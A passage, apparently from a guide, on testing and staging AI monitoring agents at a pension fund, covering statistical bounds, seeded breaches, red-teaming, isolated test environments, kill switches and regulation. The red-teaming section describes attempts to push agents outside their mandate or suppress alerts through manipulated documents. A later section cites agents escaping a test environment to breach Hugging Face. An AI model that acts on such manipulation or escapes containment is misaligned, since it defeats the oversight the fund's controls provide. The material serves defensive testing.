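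They also try requests that are only just wrong:

- a request with a credential that is 16 minutes old
- a proposed link between two companies that cites bond terms from yesterday's run
- a case that already names its recipient
- an approved correction that arrives a second time
- a request on the day after the mandate expires.

None of these should change anything. To check the tests, an engineer removes one rule at a time and confirms that at least one test fails. All the tests run again whenever someone edits a rule.

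### What a clean record proves

Nobody can try every letter a manager might write, so the fund has to judge the language model from a sample. Suppose the agents process 300 items without a serious error, such as attributing a letter to the wrong manager. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For n clean trials,

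upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors a day among 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 190 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 |

An agent that completes 300 trials without a serious error could still make 20 serious errors a day. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that.

A single error in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. If a team corrects the error and reruns the same 300 items until the agent makes no errors, the bound does not return to 1%, because the team has adjusted the agent to those items. It needs 300 new ones. Running 30 items ten times each still gives a sample of 30, not 300, for estimating how the agent will handle new documents.

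### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, the agent examines the documents from a past incident as if they had just arrived. The engineers restore the register of key people and the waiver register to their state on that date, and cut off the news feed at the same date. Otherwise the agent could find an article from the following month reporting the founder's resignation.

The model's training data may also include the outcome of the case being replayed. If newspapers covered a manager's collapse in 2021, a model trained on those articles may recognise the firm's name and treat a mild letter as alarming. It would then pass the replay using information it won't have for next year's letters.

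The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which deals with older kinds of model, mentions out-of-time testing, which means testing on a period that the developers did not use to build the model. For a language model, that period has to begin after its training data ends, so the fund divides its 120 incidents into 60 from before that date and 60 from after it. Suppose the agents find 57 of the older incidents (95%) but only 48 of the newer ones (80%), which is below the pass mark of 51. If the fund had tested only on the older incidents, the agents would have seemed excellent. With 60 incidents in each group, the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 27 percentage points, and the newer incidents may simply be harder.

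Staff separate the two explanations by changing the names, places and amounts in the older incidents. If the agents now find 49 of the 60 instead of 57, recognition probably accounts for much of the gap. This disguise works less well for a famous case, since the sequence of events can give it away, so internal exceptions that never left the fund are safer test material.

The fund can only replay incidents that somebody discovered, so the test set leaves out the kind that everyone missed. Disguising the replayed incidents does not remove this bias.

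### Seeded breaches

The compliance department writes 200 new problems, 50 for each agent, and doesn't show them to the engineers. If the agents find 180, the estimated detection rate is 90%. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about plus or minus 4 percentage points. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for rates near 100%, gives an interval of 85% to 93%. With 10 real problems a day, the agents could miss an average of 0.7 to 1.5 a day. The fund chose 180 as the pass mark because at 179 the lower end of the interval falls below 85%.

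The total can hide a weak agent. Results of 49, 48, 47 and 36 out of 50 also add up to 180, but the last agent finds only 72% of its problems. Each agent therefore has its own pass mark of 42. Even so, 50 cases give only a rough estimate. An agent that finds 45 of them could have a true detection rate from 79% to 96%.

Measuring the false alarm rate takes a much larger test. If the agents wrongly flag 20 of 400 harmless items, the estimate is 5%, with an interval of 3.3% to 7.6%. At the fund, that means between 65 and 151 false alarms a day, so the test can't show whether a team with time for 108 reviews will cope. Running the agents on two ordinary past days, or 4,000 items, narrows the range to 87 to 114. Staff only have to read the 217 or so items that the agents flag, which takes about 36 hours.

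All these figures are valid only if the seeded problems resemble real ones. If a compliance officer writes "has stepped back from day-to-day management" in 20 letters, those letters test only the agent's response to that phrase. So the fund asks several people to write the cases and borrows wording from genuine letters.

### Running the same case eight times

The FSB draft includes stability among the dimensions of performance, which covers whether the same query produces different outputs at different times. It describes a possible gap between capability and reliability, where a system can do a task but not consistently enough to depend on. If an agent succeeds in 95% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is

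0.95⁸ = 66%

Two agents can both average 95% on the 200 seeded cases even if one's errors are independent between runs and the other's are not. The first has a 95% chance of getting each case right on each run, so it gets about 133 cases right all eight times and almost never fails one all eight times. The second always gets the same 190 cases right and fails the other 10. A single run of each case could not distinguish them.

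The two agents need different fixes. If the first agent read every document twice, it would miss a problem both times in only 0.25% of cases. But if its false alarms were equally random, escalating everything flagged in either reading would raise them from 99.5 to 194 a day. Reading twice would not help the second agent, which needs a change to its prompt, tools or model.

The fund runs all 200 cases eight times but takes the detection rate from the first run only, as specified in the signed pass marks. It gives most weight to inconsistent results across runs from the external-manager agent, because that agent normally reads each letter once. The portfolio agent sees the same position every morning, so it may catch a problem it missed the day before.

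### Searching among the dismissed items

Reading a small random sample of the items the agents dismissed will usually not reveal a missed problem. Under setting A, the more sensitive of the fund's two cutoffs, the agents leave about 1,892 items a day unescalated, and one of these is a real problem. A random sample of 100 from that day's items has about a 95% chance of leaving that problem out.

A clean sample of 100 is also almost useless as evidence. By the 3/n rule, the error rate could still be as high as 3%, or 57 missed problems a day, but the fund has only 10 real problems a day. For a 95% chance of finding one miss, the three reviewers would have to read about 5,700 items, which would take them more than 50 working days.

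The fund therefore favours items that almost reached the cutoff, as in its daily checks. Suppose the agents run on 20 past days, and staff can afford to read 1,000 of the 37,830 items they dismiss. The true numbers of misses below are for illustration, since the fund would not know them:

| Agent's score | Dismissed items | Misses among them | Items read | Misses staff can expect to find | Each find represents |
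|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–39 | 1,830 | 12 | 800 | 5.2 | 2.3 misses |
| 0–29 | 36,000 | 8 | 200 | 0.04 | 180 misses |

Reading 1,000 items at random would turn up about 0.5 misses, so the weighted sample finds ten times as many. To estimate the total, staff multiply the number of misses found in each row by the number of dismissed items in that row, then divide by the number read. Five misses found in the upper row suggest about 11 there in all. Adding up the misses without these weights would count those among low-scoring items far too little.

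The lower row remains a problem. If staff read 200 low-scoring items and find no misses, there could still be as many as 540 among the 36,000. Weighted sampling is a good way to collect examples of the agents' mistakes, but it can't rule out a large group of problems that the agents rate as harmless. Seeded breaches help because the fund knows about every one of them, whatever score the agents give it.

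An independent search offers another estimate of how many problems the agents miss. Suppose the fund's internal auditors found 60 problems in last spring's records without help from the agents. If the agents run on the same records and flag 54 of the 60, their detection rate is about 90%, with an interval of 80% to 95%. If they flag 900 real problems in total, there were probably about 900 / 0.9 = 1,000, and they missed about 100. The estimate is too optimistic if the auditors and the agents both find the obvious problems and overlook the subtle ones.

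### Errors that several agents share

If all four agents run on one model, a phrase that misleads one of them can also mislead the others, and a supplier's update can change all four at once. The Federal Reserve guidance recommends assessing this kind of aggregate risk, which arises when several models rely on common assumptions, data or methods.

The fund can measure how often both agents miss the same event. The takeover of a manager's parent company, for example, may appear both in a company announcement that the markets agent reads and in a letter that the external-manager agent reads. Suppose staff write 200 such pairs of test documents and each agent misses 20 of the events. If their errors were independent, the fund would expect both to miss only two of the same events (0.1 × 0.1 × 200). If both miss the same 12, the second agent catches only eight of the first one's 20 misses, which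 is 40% rather than the 90% expected from independent errors.

Replacing the model behind one agent may reduce the overlap, but two models trained on similar text can still share a weakness. The FSB draft says comparisons are most helpful when the other system takes a different perspective, for instance by using other data or methods. The fund's nightly comparison with the custodian's records does this because it uses neither a language model nor the manager's letter.

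### Taking data away

The engineers list 20 kinds of fault for the missing-data test. They remove a page from a letter, repeat last Friday's prices, withhold a quarterly letter, make a contract impossible to open and replace the model's answer with an empty one. They also enter a price of −1, the default value that misled Citigroup's trader.

Each fault should produce a hard trigger or an entry on the list of unfinished documents. Ordinary code detects most of these faults, so the fund accepts no failures. The agent must never treat a document as safer because part of it is missing. Testers therefore run some letters once with the page that describes the problem and once without it, and confirm that the shorter version still reaches a person.

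Serious failures often result from several faults occurring together, as Citigroup's did. The engineers therefore also test all 190 pairs of the 20 faults, which software can do overnight. JPMorgan Chase similarly recommends evaluating the whole workflow, including how the agent retrieves documents, calls tools and uses its memory.

### Pushing the agent outside its mandate

Staff who did not build the agents now try to make them misbehave, a practice known as red-teaming. JPMorgan Chase suggests red-teaming for higher-risk uses, to see whether someone can get an agent to act outside its purpose, its authority or the firm's policies. At the fund, a tester asks the external-manager agent to compare two managers' fees, writes a letter requesting an urgent reply, or urges the portfolio agent to raise a warning level "just for today". Other testers try to pass a message from one agent to another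 through the review queue or a register.

The fund counts the prohibited actions the model proposes separately from those that take effect. If the model proposes 12 in 300 attempts and the check blocks all 12, the agents pass the test. But the model still proposed a prohibited action in about 4% of attempts, so a gap in the rules could let one take effect.

Besides checking that actions are blocked, the test checks whether manipulated documents can keep the agent from reporting a problem, which is what a manager with something to hide would want. Half of the testers' documents therefore contain a real problem as well as the manipulation. The fund compares the agent's detection rate on these documents with its rate on the same documents without the manipulation.

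The 3/n rule is weak protection against deliberate attacks. After 300 failed attempts, the fund can put an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate of similar attempts. But attackers don't choose their attempts at random, and anyone who finds a wording that works will use it every time.

### Keeping the tests away from real systems

A test that invites an agent to break rules can do damage if the agent can escape the test environment, as happened when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, includes the breach among the recent incidents that have intensified the debate over AI oversight.

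The fund's agents have far fewer tools than an agent built to find security flaws, but they also need an isolated test environment. Labeling an environment as a test does not isolate it. If a test machine has a working internet connection or a password that also opens a live system, an agent looking for another way to finish its task may use either one.

The fund runs its tests on separate machines, with copies of the data and passwords that work nowhere else. The only outside connection is to the model's supplier, and software records all traffic on that connection. Before each test, a program tries to reach ten other outside addresses from the test machine, and the test starts only if all ten attempts fail. The fictional managers have email addresses that nobody can register, so a message that got out would reach no one.

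The FSB draft also recommends limiting agents' contact with outside systems until an institution is confident that they can interact safely. But an isolated test copy can gradually diverge from the real system, so the fund compares digital fingerprints of the rules and prompts in both to make sure it deploys what it tested.

### A full escalation drill

The last test checks whether the software escalates a case when people don't respond. At 3 p.m. on a Friday, the compliance department plants a formal notice that another firm has bought manager 12. The department has already asked Helen Marsh, the head of investment risk, not to respond. The software should remind her at 3.15 and assign the case to her deputy, Peter Dunn, at 3.30. If he doesn't answer either, it should telephone the head of compliance at 4.

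In the first drill, Dunn accepted the case at 3.40 but couldn't open the contract. The software had not excluded him because the staff directory listed him as having access, but the document store denied his request. Every component had passed its own tests. The engineers corrected the mismatch, and compliance repeated the drill with a different manager.

Reviewers know that drills will take place in December, but not the dates. In one drill, a confirmed change of control places a hold only in a test copy of the payments system. Other drills exclude both Marsh and Dunn from a case, deliver 284 alerts in six seconds, or restart the agents after a day's outage.

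A successful drill is weak statistical evidence of reliability. At 95% confidence, one clean trial is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%, and ten clean trials are compatible with a rate as high as 26%. Drills are still worthwhile because they uncover specific faults that someone can correct, such as a missing permission or an old telephone number.

### What public benchmarks leave out

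A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. It can help the fund choose a model to test, but it can't replace the fund's own tests. *FinVerBench*, the test on errors in financial statements, comes closest to monitoring work. *FinVault* and the banking tasks in AgentDojo mainly measure whether an attacker can make an agent misbehave.

The fund can't apply such scores directly, partly because real problems are rare in its work. On a test set in which half the items contain a problem, an agent with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% would be right in about 95% of its alerts. At the fund, where one item in 200 is a real problem, the same agent would be right in about 8%. The fund's reviewers would therefore spend a great deal of time on false alarms like those that models raised in *FinVerBench*.

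A benchmark score also measures a particular model with a particular prompt and tools. It doesn't measure whether the fund's permission check blocks a contract the agent needs, or whether Dunn can open the file. Once the tasks are public, their answers may end up in the training data of later models, as past incidents do.

### The gap in the American guidance

American banks have official guidance on testing their models, but it excludes AI agents. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. A footnote in the new guidance describes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and places both outside its scope. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026),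 the bulletin that announced the change, repeats the exclusion and says a request for information on banks' use of such systems will follow.

Banks still have to control their agents. Under the same footnote, they should use their own risk management and governance practices to decide which controls are appropriate. The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. But they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

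The guidance can cover some parts of an agent and not others. If a bank copied the pension fund's design, the guidance would not cover the language model. It would not cover the permission check either, because it also excludes rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It would probably cover a separate statistical model trained to predict the language model's mistakes.

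In place of dedicated rules, firms extend what they already have. JPMorgan Chase reports that adapting its existing governance and risk frameworks to agents has worked best. Firms can borrow much of the April guidance in the same way. Two examples are "effective challenge", a critical review by experts with the knowledge, independence and standing to get changes made, and comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. The pension fund borrows both, although these agencies do not supervise it.

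On 4 November, the OCC addressed part of the gap with a framework for its bank examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The full text (OCC, 2026) has 16 components, including testing, performance monitoring and independent challenge. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says the framework supplements existing model risk management without creating a separate regime, and that the OCC prepared it with the help of AI. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) stresses that it sets no new requirements and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

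Under the OCC's framework, as Steptoe explains, validating a system once may not be enough when its outputs vary or a supplier can change it. This supports both repeated runs and the fund's rule that a new model or prompt needs new tests. The framework also ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure, so higher-risk uses may warrant more rigorous testing. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* gives the OCC's example of a simple agent that can initiate transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

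A read-only monitoring agent would probably rank well below a payment agent on that scale. An institution that considered only the agent's powers might then test too little for missed problems, which can be expensive even when the agent can't change anything.

In October, the three federal agencies were already asking banks what limits they place on agents, whether they can audit an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down, according to Khaleej Times. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, have their own list of questions, documents and risk tiers. The FDIC has also asked for advice on how its technology examiners can tell controlled experiments from unsafe adoption, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. A bank would have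 a fairly strong answer to examiners if it had signed and dated its pass marks before the first run and kept the failed results along with the good ones.

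## Widening use in stages and withdrawing permissions

After the December tests, the pension fund lets its agents start on live data, but restricts them much more than their mandates do. Prepared cases can't show how an agent will cope with months of ordinary work, and a deployment mistake can make even carefully tested software fail. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million through such a mistake in 2012. Its software used fixed rules rather than a language model, but the failure helps show what a staged rollout has to check.

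### Knight Capital's missed server

Knight's trading made up about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its automated router, SMARS, split large orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. This code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code also reused the software switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

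Power Peg used to count the shares it traded and stop when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

From 27 July, Knight copied the new code to its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one of them. Nobody reviewed the work, and no written procedure required a review. The American markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what followed in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013):

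1. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
2. When orders for the new programme arrived, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the reused switch started Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was complete and kept sending more.
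3. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account. Their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit or raise alerts, and it fell behind as the volume grew.
4. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven good servers, which then started Power Peg too.
5. Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. From 212 customer orders it had made 4 million trades. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion short in 74 others.

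Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute that the router kept running. It had given the internal account a $2 million limit but had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders, so the orders continued after the account exceeded it. Knight also had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and they spent the time looking for the cause instead of disconnecting the router.

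Knight's rollout was staged, but this gave no protection because nobody checked one stage before starting the next. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the failure by simply double-checking the servers or by treating the emails as part of its monitoring.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders. It later paid $12 million to settle charges over the 2012 failure. These were the first charges the SEC brought under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

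### What trading rules already require

The SEC adopted that rule, Rule 15c3-5, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Brokers with direct access to a market must have controls that prevent erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders above preset credit or capital limits. A tool that displays positions after the trades, like Knight's, does not meet this requirement. Brokers must also review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. These are the original terms, so a broker should check for later amendments.

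The European Union has more detailed rules on putting algorithms into use. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Several of its requirements have a close equivalent at the pension fund:

| Subject | RTS 6 for a trading algorithm | The pension fund's version |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A person whom senior management designates authorises each deployment or substantial update | The owner and the head of compliance sign each stage |
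| Limits before deployment | Number of instruments, order values, positions and trading venues | Number of managers, documents a day and tool requests |
| Repeated actions | The system shuts off after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person turns it back on | A run ends after 15 tool requests, and the owner receives the unfinished document |
| Changes | The firm records when each material change happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it | The same record for models, prompts, tools and data sources |
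| Emergency stop | The firm can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders | The fund can cut off one agent or all four |
| Continuity | The firm tests its shutdown and backup arrangements every year | A drill every quarter |

In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) notes that RTS 6 does not specifically address AI and suggests that firms cover AI in their yearly self-assessments. ESMA says the briefing is non-binding and complements the existing requirements. The UK has its own version of RTS 6. According to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*, the FCA has proposed moving parts of a related standard, RTS 7, into its rulebook and revoking another, RTS 8.

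### Where the comparison with trading fails

None of these EU rules applies directly to the fund's agents. ESMA does not count the use of an algorithm as algorithmic trading if the algorithm only informs a trader of an opportunity and the order isn't executed by an algorithm. But if an agent's alert also set the size or timing of an order, ESMA would treat the result as algorithmic trading even if a trader had to approve every order. Adding a "suggested sale" field that feeds the order system would therefore be a major change to the alert.

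A cap on order size stops the largest trading mistakes, but a cap on a monitoring agent's alerts could hide a real problem on a busy day. The fund therefore limits how many managers depend on the agent but not how many problems it may report.

Trading errors tend to appear quickly in prices and positions, but a departure that a monitoring agent misses may stay hidden for months. A quiet first week is therefore little evidence of how well the agent works.

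The biggest difference is that disconnecting Knight's router would have ended the harm at once, whereas if the fund disconnects a monitor, problems continue to arise and nobody reports them. Every plan for stopping an agent therefore needs to include a way to cover its work.

### Five stages

The fund uses five stages, each giving the agent's output more influence:

- In shadow mode, the agent runs on live data and nobody acts on its output.
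- Next, reviewers receive its alerts, while analysts continue to read all letters and notices as before.
- In the third stage, the fund relies on the alerts and the analysts stop reading everything.
- The agent may then gain the right to dismiss one type of low-risk case.
- Finally, it may take one kind of narrow, reversible action without approval.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Cap | Minimum time | Condition for moving back |
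|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Passes in all six December tests | 3 managers | One quarter | A prohibited action takes effect, and the fund stops the agent |
| Alerts alongside the existing process | The log accounts for every document, and the agent finds 18 of 20 seeded cases | 12 managers, then 40 | One quarter at each size | The agent finds fewer than half the seeded cases for any group of managers |
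| Alerts relied on | The agent finds 90 of 100 seeded cases, and analysts find no departure or change of control that it missed | 40 managers | One year | It finds fewer than 42 of 50 seeded cases in a quarter, or misses a change of control |
| Dismissing low-risk cases | 300 cases of one type in a row, none of them real | One type, 5 cases a day, no hard triggers | Six months | A reviewer finds one real problem among the dismissed cases |
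| Narrow reversible actions | An analyst accepts 150 proposals in a row unchanged, and the fund has tested how to undo them | One kind of action, 3 a day | Six months | A wrong change goes unnoticed for more than a day |

The early stages last at least a quarter because managers write quarterly letters. A six-week trial could end before some of them had sent one.

Moving the agent to a later stage requires the signatures of the owner and the head of compliance. The owner alone can move it back, and can do so at once. If moving it back needed both signatures, an agent that people had doubts about would keep its permissions while they arranged a meeting. The final two stages also need a new mandate, because the current one prohibits dismissals and changes to other systems.

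### From 3 managers to 40

The external-manager agent starts with three managers on 4 January 2027. Suppose each manager generates three documents a day, mostly news items, and one document in 200 contains a real problem. A quarter has about 60 working days:

| Managers | Documents in a quarter | Real problems to expect | Share the agent could still be missing after a perfect record |
|---|---|---|---|
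| 3 | 540 | 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 2,160 | 11 | 24% |
| 40 | 7,200 | 36 | 8% |

The right-hand column uses the same 95% bound as the December tests. Three managers are enough to show whether documents arrive, contracts open and reports make sense, but not whether the agent reliably finds problems. The gates (the conditions for widening use) therefore use seeded cases as well as live results. At every gate, the log must also account for every document, and the agent must raise false alarms on no more than 7% of harmless documents.

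The agent passes its first gate at the end of March, finding 19 of 20 seeded cases and raising 27 false alarms. From April, it covers 12 managers alongside the analysts. To expand to 40 managers, it has to find at least 45 of 50 new seeded cases. An agent with a true detection rate of 80% would pass this gate about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 95% would pass 96% of the time. But an agent with a rate of exactly 90% would fail 38% of the time, so a failure calls for an investigation before anyone concludes that the agent is bad.

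At the end of June, the agent finds 41 of the 50 seeded problems and fails. It has met the other conditions, and its developers point out that most of the misses were in combined letters, which cover several of a manager's funds. The agent found three of the 10 problems in these letters, compared with 38 of the 40 in ordinary letters. In the same quarter, the analysts found a real departure that the agent had missed in a combined letter.

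Helen Marsh, the agent's owner, could accept 41 as close enough, but that would make the pass mark meaningless. It would be more reasonable to widen use only for managers who write ordinary letters, where the agent found 95% of the problems. But she would be choosing that group after seeing the results, so she would need new cases to confirm the rate.

She keeps the cap at 12 managers for another quarter. The four managers who write combined letters go back to shadow mode, so that no one assumes they are fine because the agent has flagged nothing. The mandate expires on 30 June, and she renews it until the end of the year without widening it.

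The engineers change the prompt so the reader model fills in a separate form for each fund in a letter. To avoid repeating Knight's narrow response to its 2011 loss, they also test other unusual layouts, such as a departure that appears only in an appendix. In September, the agent finds 47 of 50 new cases, including 18 of 20 in combined letters, and passes.

The agent covers all 40 managers from October, still alongside the analysts, and the fund can begin to rely on it in January 2028 if it passes the next gate. The failure delays this by a quarter. Over that quarter, the analysts read about 20 letters and notices a day from all 40 managers, which takes 200 hours and costs $24,000 at the fund's usual rate. That is expensive, but much less than the $200,000 the fund might lose by overlooking one change of control.

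### When the agent may dismiss a case

With 40 managers, the agent should raise about 6.5 alerts a day. Suppose two of them come from news stories about a departure that a reviewer has already dealt with. These repeat alerts are the best candidates for dismissal, because a person has already judged the departure itself.

The fund's cost rule sets a review threshold of 1%, so the fund has to show that fewer than 1% of the repeats are real problems. That takes about 300 repeats in a row without a real problem, which at two a day is 150 working days, or about seven months. To avoid automation bias, reviewers judge these cases without seeing that the agent would have dismissed them.

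If the fund changes the model every six months, the count never reaches 300 for any one version. The fund can run a new version on the stored cases overnight and keep the evidence for the cases that the new version also dismisses. But the new version may also dismiss cases that the old one would have escalated, and the fund has no such evidence for those cases.

Once the agent has permission to dismiss cases, the software still sends one in five dismissed cases to a reviewer, or about 100 a year. Dismissal saves the fund at most $10,000 a year in review costs, before subtracting the cost of these checks. If 1% of the dismissed cases were real, the losses would cancel out the saving.

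Letting the agent take a reversible action without approval is even harder to justify. For example, the agent might mark someone in the register of key people as "departure reported", with the mark disappearing after five days. An analyst needs two minutes to approve a mark, which costs $4, and a wrong mark might cause $200 of extra work. Approval is worthwhile only if more than 2% of the marks are wrong, so 150 correct proposals in a row would be enough to justify dropping approval. At 100 proposals a year, collecting them would take 18 months, and the change would then save $400 a year.

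The pension fund could sensibly stop at the third stage. An institution with thousands of similar cases a day would collect the evidence faster and save more. This may be why Norway's sovereign wealth fund expects some of its agents to make limited decisions eventually.

### What the FCA's testing programmes have published

The FCA runs two programmes that resemble the early stages. It says its Supercharged Sandbox is for firms still experimenting with AI, and AI Live Testing is for those ready to use it in live markets. The second live-testing group includes Barclays, Experian and UBS, and its projects include payments by agents and the detection of money laundering. The FCA (2026) said this group would start in April and finish by the end of the year, with an evaluation report in the first quarter of 2027.

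In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which draws partly on lessons from both programmes. It contains 20 short case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA considers the examples of good practice relevant to agents as well as to older kinds of AI.

National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some firms started using AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, that staff had no clear way to escalate risks, and that adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that other firms did not adapt their monitoring when their systems changed. The FCA expects firms to maintain fallback options.

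Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, presented the findings in a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). The Paypers reports that agents need "continuous, conditional assurance" and that firms' incident reporting must cover significant failures and near-misses. For the pension fund, the departure that only its analysts noticed would count as a near-miss. In November the FCA added a page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on its expectations for firms and technology providers.

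Most firms' agents still seem to have limited authority. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that fully answered a Bank of England and FCA survey had deployed agents. They mostly used them to support decisions that people make and carry out. The FCA's examples of good practice, which it calls illustrative, support widening use in stages, but each institution has to decide how long each stage should last and how many errors to accept.

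### Changes that reopen an approval

Under the mandate, a new model, prompt, tool or data source needs fresh approval, because it can alter the agent's behaviour in ways earlier tests did not measure. ESMA similarly defines a material change to a trading algorithm as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. ESMA's examples include new data feeds, new alert triggers and retrained machine learning components.

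| Change | What may no longer hold | Tests to repeat | Time in shadow mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Every judgement, and the meaning of the agent's scores | All except the escalation drill, plus a new count of what the scores mean | One quarter |
| New prompt | The agent's judgements, its scores and its resistance to misleading text | Replay, seeded breaches, missing data, attempts to push it outside its mandate | Two weeks |
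| New tool | The limits on what the agent can reach or do | Unit tests, seeded breaches, missing data, attempts to push it outside its mandate | Two weeks |
| New data source | Who may receive its reports, and which outsiders can influence it | The same as for a new tool, plus a check of the information barriers | One month |

While the new version runs in shadow mode, the old one continues to send alerts, and staff can compare the two by checking only the documents on which they disagree. Over four weeks, both versions would read 2,400 documents from the 40 managers. If they disagreed about 2%, staff would have to read only 48 documents to see which version was right. This comparison would not reveal problems that both versions missed, so staff still need seeded cases.

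Small changes can add up. Suppose the engineers adjust the prompt 10 times and each adjustment lowers the detection rate by one percentage point. The test with 200 seeded cases would probably not reveal any single loss, but the rate would fall from 90% to 80%. ESMA warns firms that changes to trading algorithms can add up in the same way. The fund therefore compares each new version with both the one it replaces and the last one that went through all the tests.

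A supplier may also change a model without changing its name, so every morning the software gives each agent the same 20 test documents and compares the answers with earlier ones. If the answers suddenly differ, the owner treats the agent as a new version until she knows the cause, although the difference doesn't prove that the agent has become worse. If the supplier withdraws the old version before the new one has passed, the analysts take over the agent's work.

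### The kill switch and its drill

A kill switch is a control outside the agent that stops it and cuts off its access. The fund's switch works in this order:

1. The permission check refuses all further requests from the agent. Cancelling its right to new credentials isn't enough, because an existing one would remain valid for up to 15 minutes.
2. The software freezes the agent's proposed corrections, including any that an analyst has approved but the register has not yet received. Alerts stay in the review queue, marked as coming from a stopped agent, because they may still be right.
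3. The scheduler starts no new runs, and the software saves the log and the agent's memory for investigators.
4. The external-manager team receives a list of the documents that the agent had not finished and those that it may have misjudged.

ESMA says that trading firms should be able to withdraw all orders, or any subset of them, with a single decision. The fund's switch can likewise stop one agent or all four. It does not stop the ordinary code that checks limits, recognises formal notices and compares custody records, so most hard triggers still work.

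The mandate lists the situations in which the owner or her deputy should use the switch, because Knight's staff had no such guidance. These include a prohibited action that takes effect, a leak of confidential data and reports that name the wrong managers. The owner or deputy stops the agent before looking for the cause or attempting a repair.

If the agent is only suspected of missing problems, stopping it may make matters worse, because an agent that finds 70% of problems is still useful if analysts also read the documents. The owner instead moves the agent back to the second stage and has analysts read the documents again.

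The fund practises stopping the agent completely every quarter. In the drill on 11 May 2027, the compliance department tells Peter Dunn at 10 a.m. that the agent has begun to confuse managers. He uses the switch, and the check refuses the agent's next request within seconds. But at 10:04 a correction that an analyst had approved just before the stop still goes into the register, because the software that writes to the register runs separately and did not check the switch. The engineers change the software to check the switch before every write, and the next drill repeats the situation.

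The drill also tests the manual process. When the agent covers 40 managers, it reads about 120 documents a day, 20 of them letters and notices and the rest news. Two analysts working six hours each can read 72 of them. They read the letters and notices first and then 52 news items, leaving 48 unread. A keyword search for the names of key people helps them choose which news to read, but it won't find every relevant story the agent would have identified.

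They also have to check some of the agent's earlier work. If Dunn stops it on a Tuesday morning and it last passed a check on Friday morning, 240 documents from Friday and Monday are in doubt. Rereading them takes 40 hours, more than three days of the two analysts' time, while new documents keep arriving. The fund would need extra staff or would have to skip some documents, and the owner should record which ones.

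Analysts lose practice once the fund relies on the agent, so one day a month they read all letters and notices themselves, without seeing the agent's conclusions. The fund also compares their results with the agent's to check for anything the agent missed.

### Removing old permissions and retiring an agent

Permissions often remain after they are no longer needed because removing them isn't urgent for anyone. Knight left Power Peg on its servers for nine years after it stopped using the function. At each mandate renewal, the owner checks the audit log for tools and sources the agent has not used in the past six months.

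Lack of use alone is not a good reason to remove access. The agent may have gone six months without opening a change-of-control clause because nobody bought any of the managers. The owner asks whether the agent's question still requires the source. If it does, the permission stays, and a seeded case tests that it still works. If it doesn't, the engineers remove it and rerun the seeded breaches to check that the agent still finds as many.

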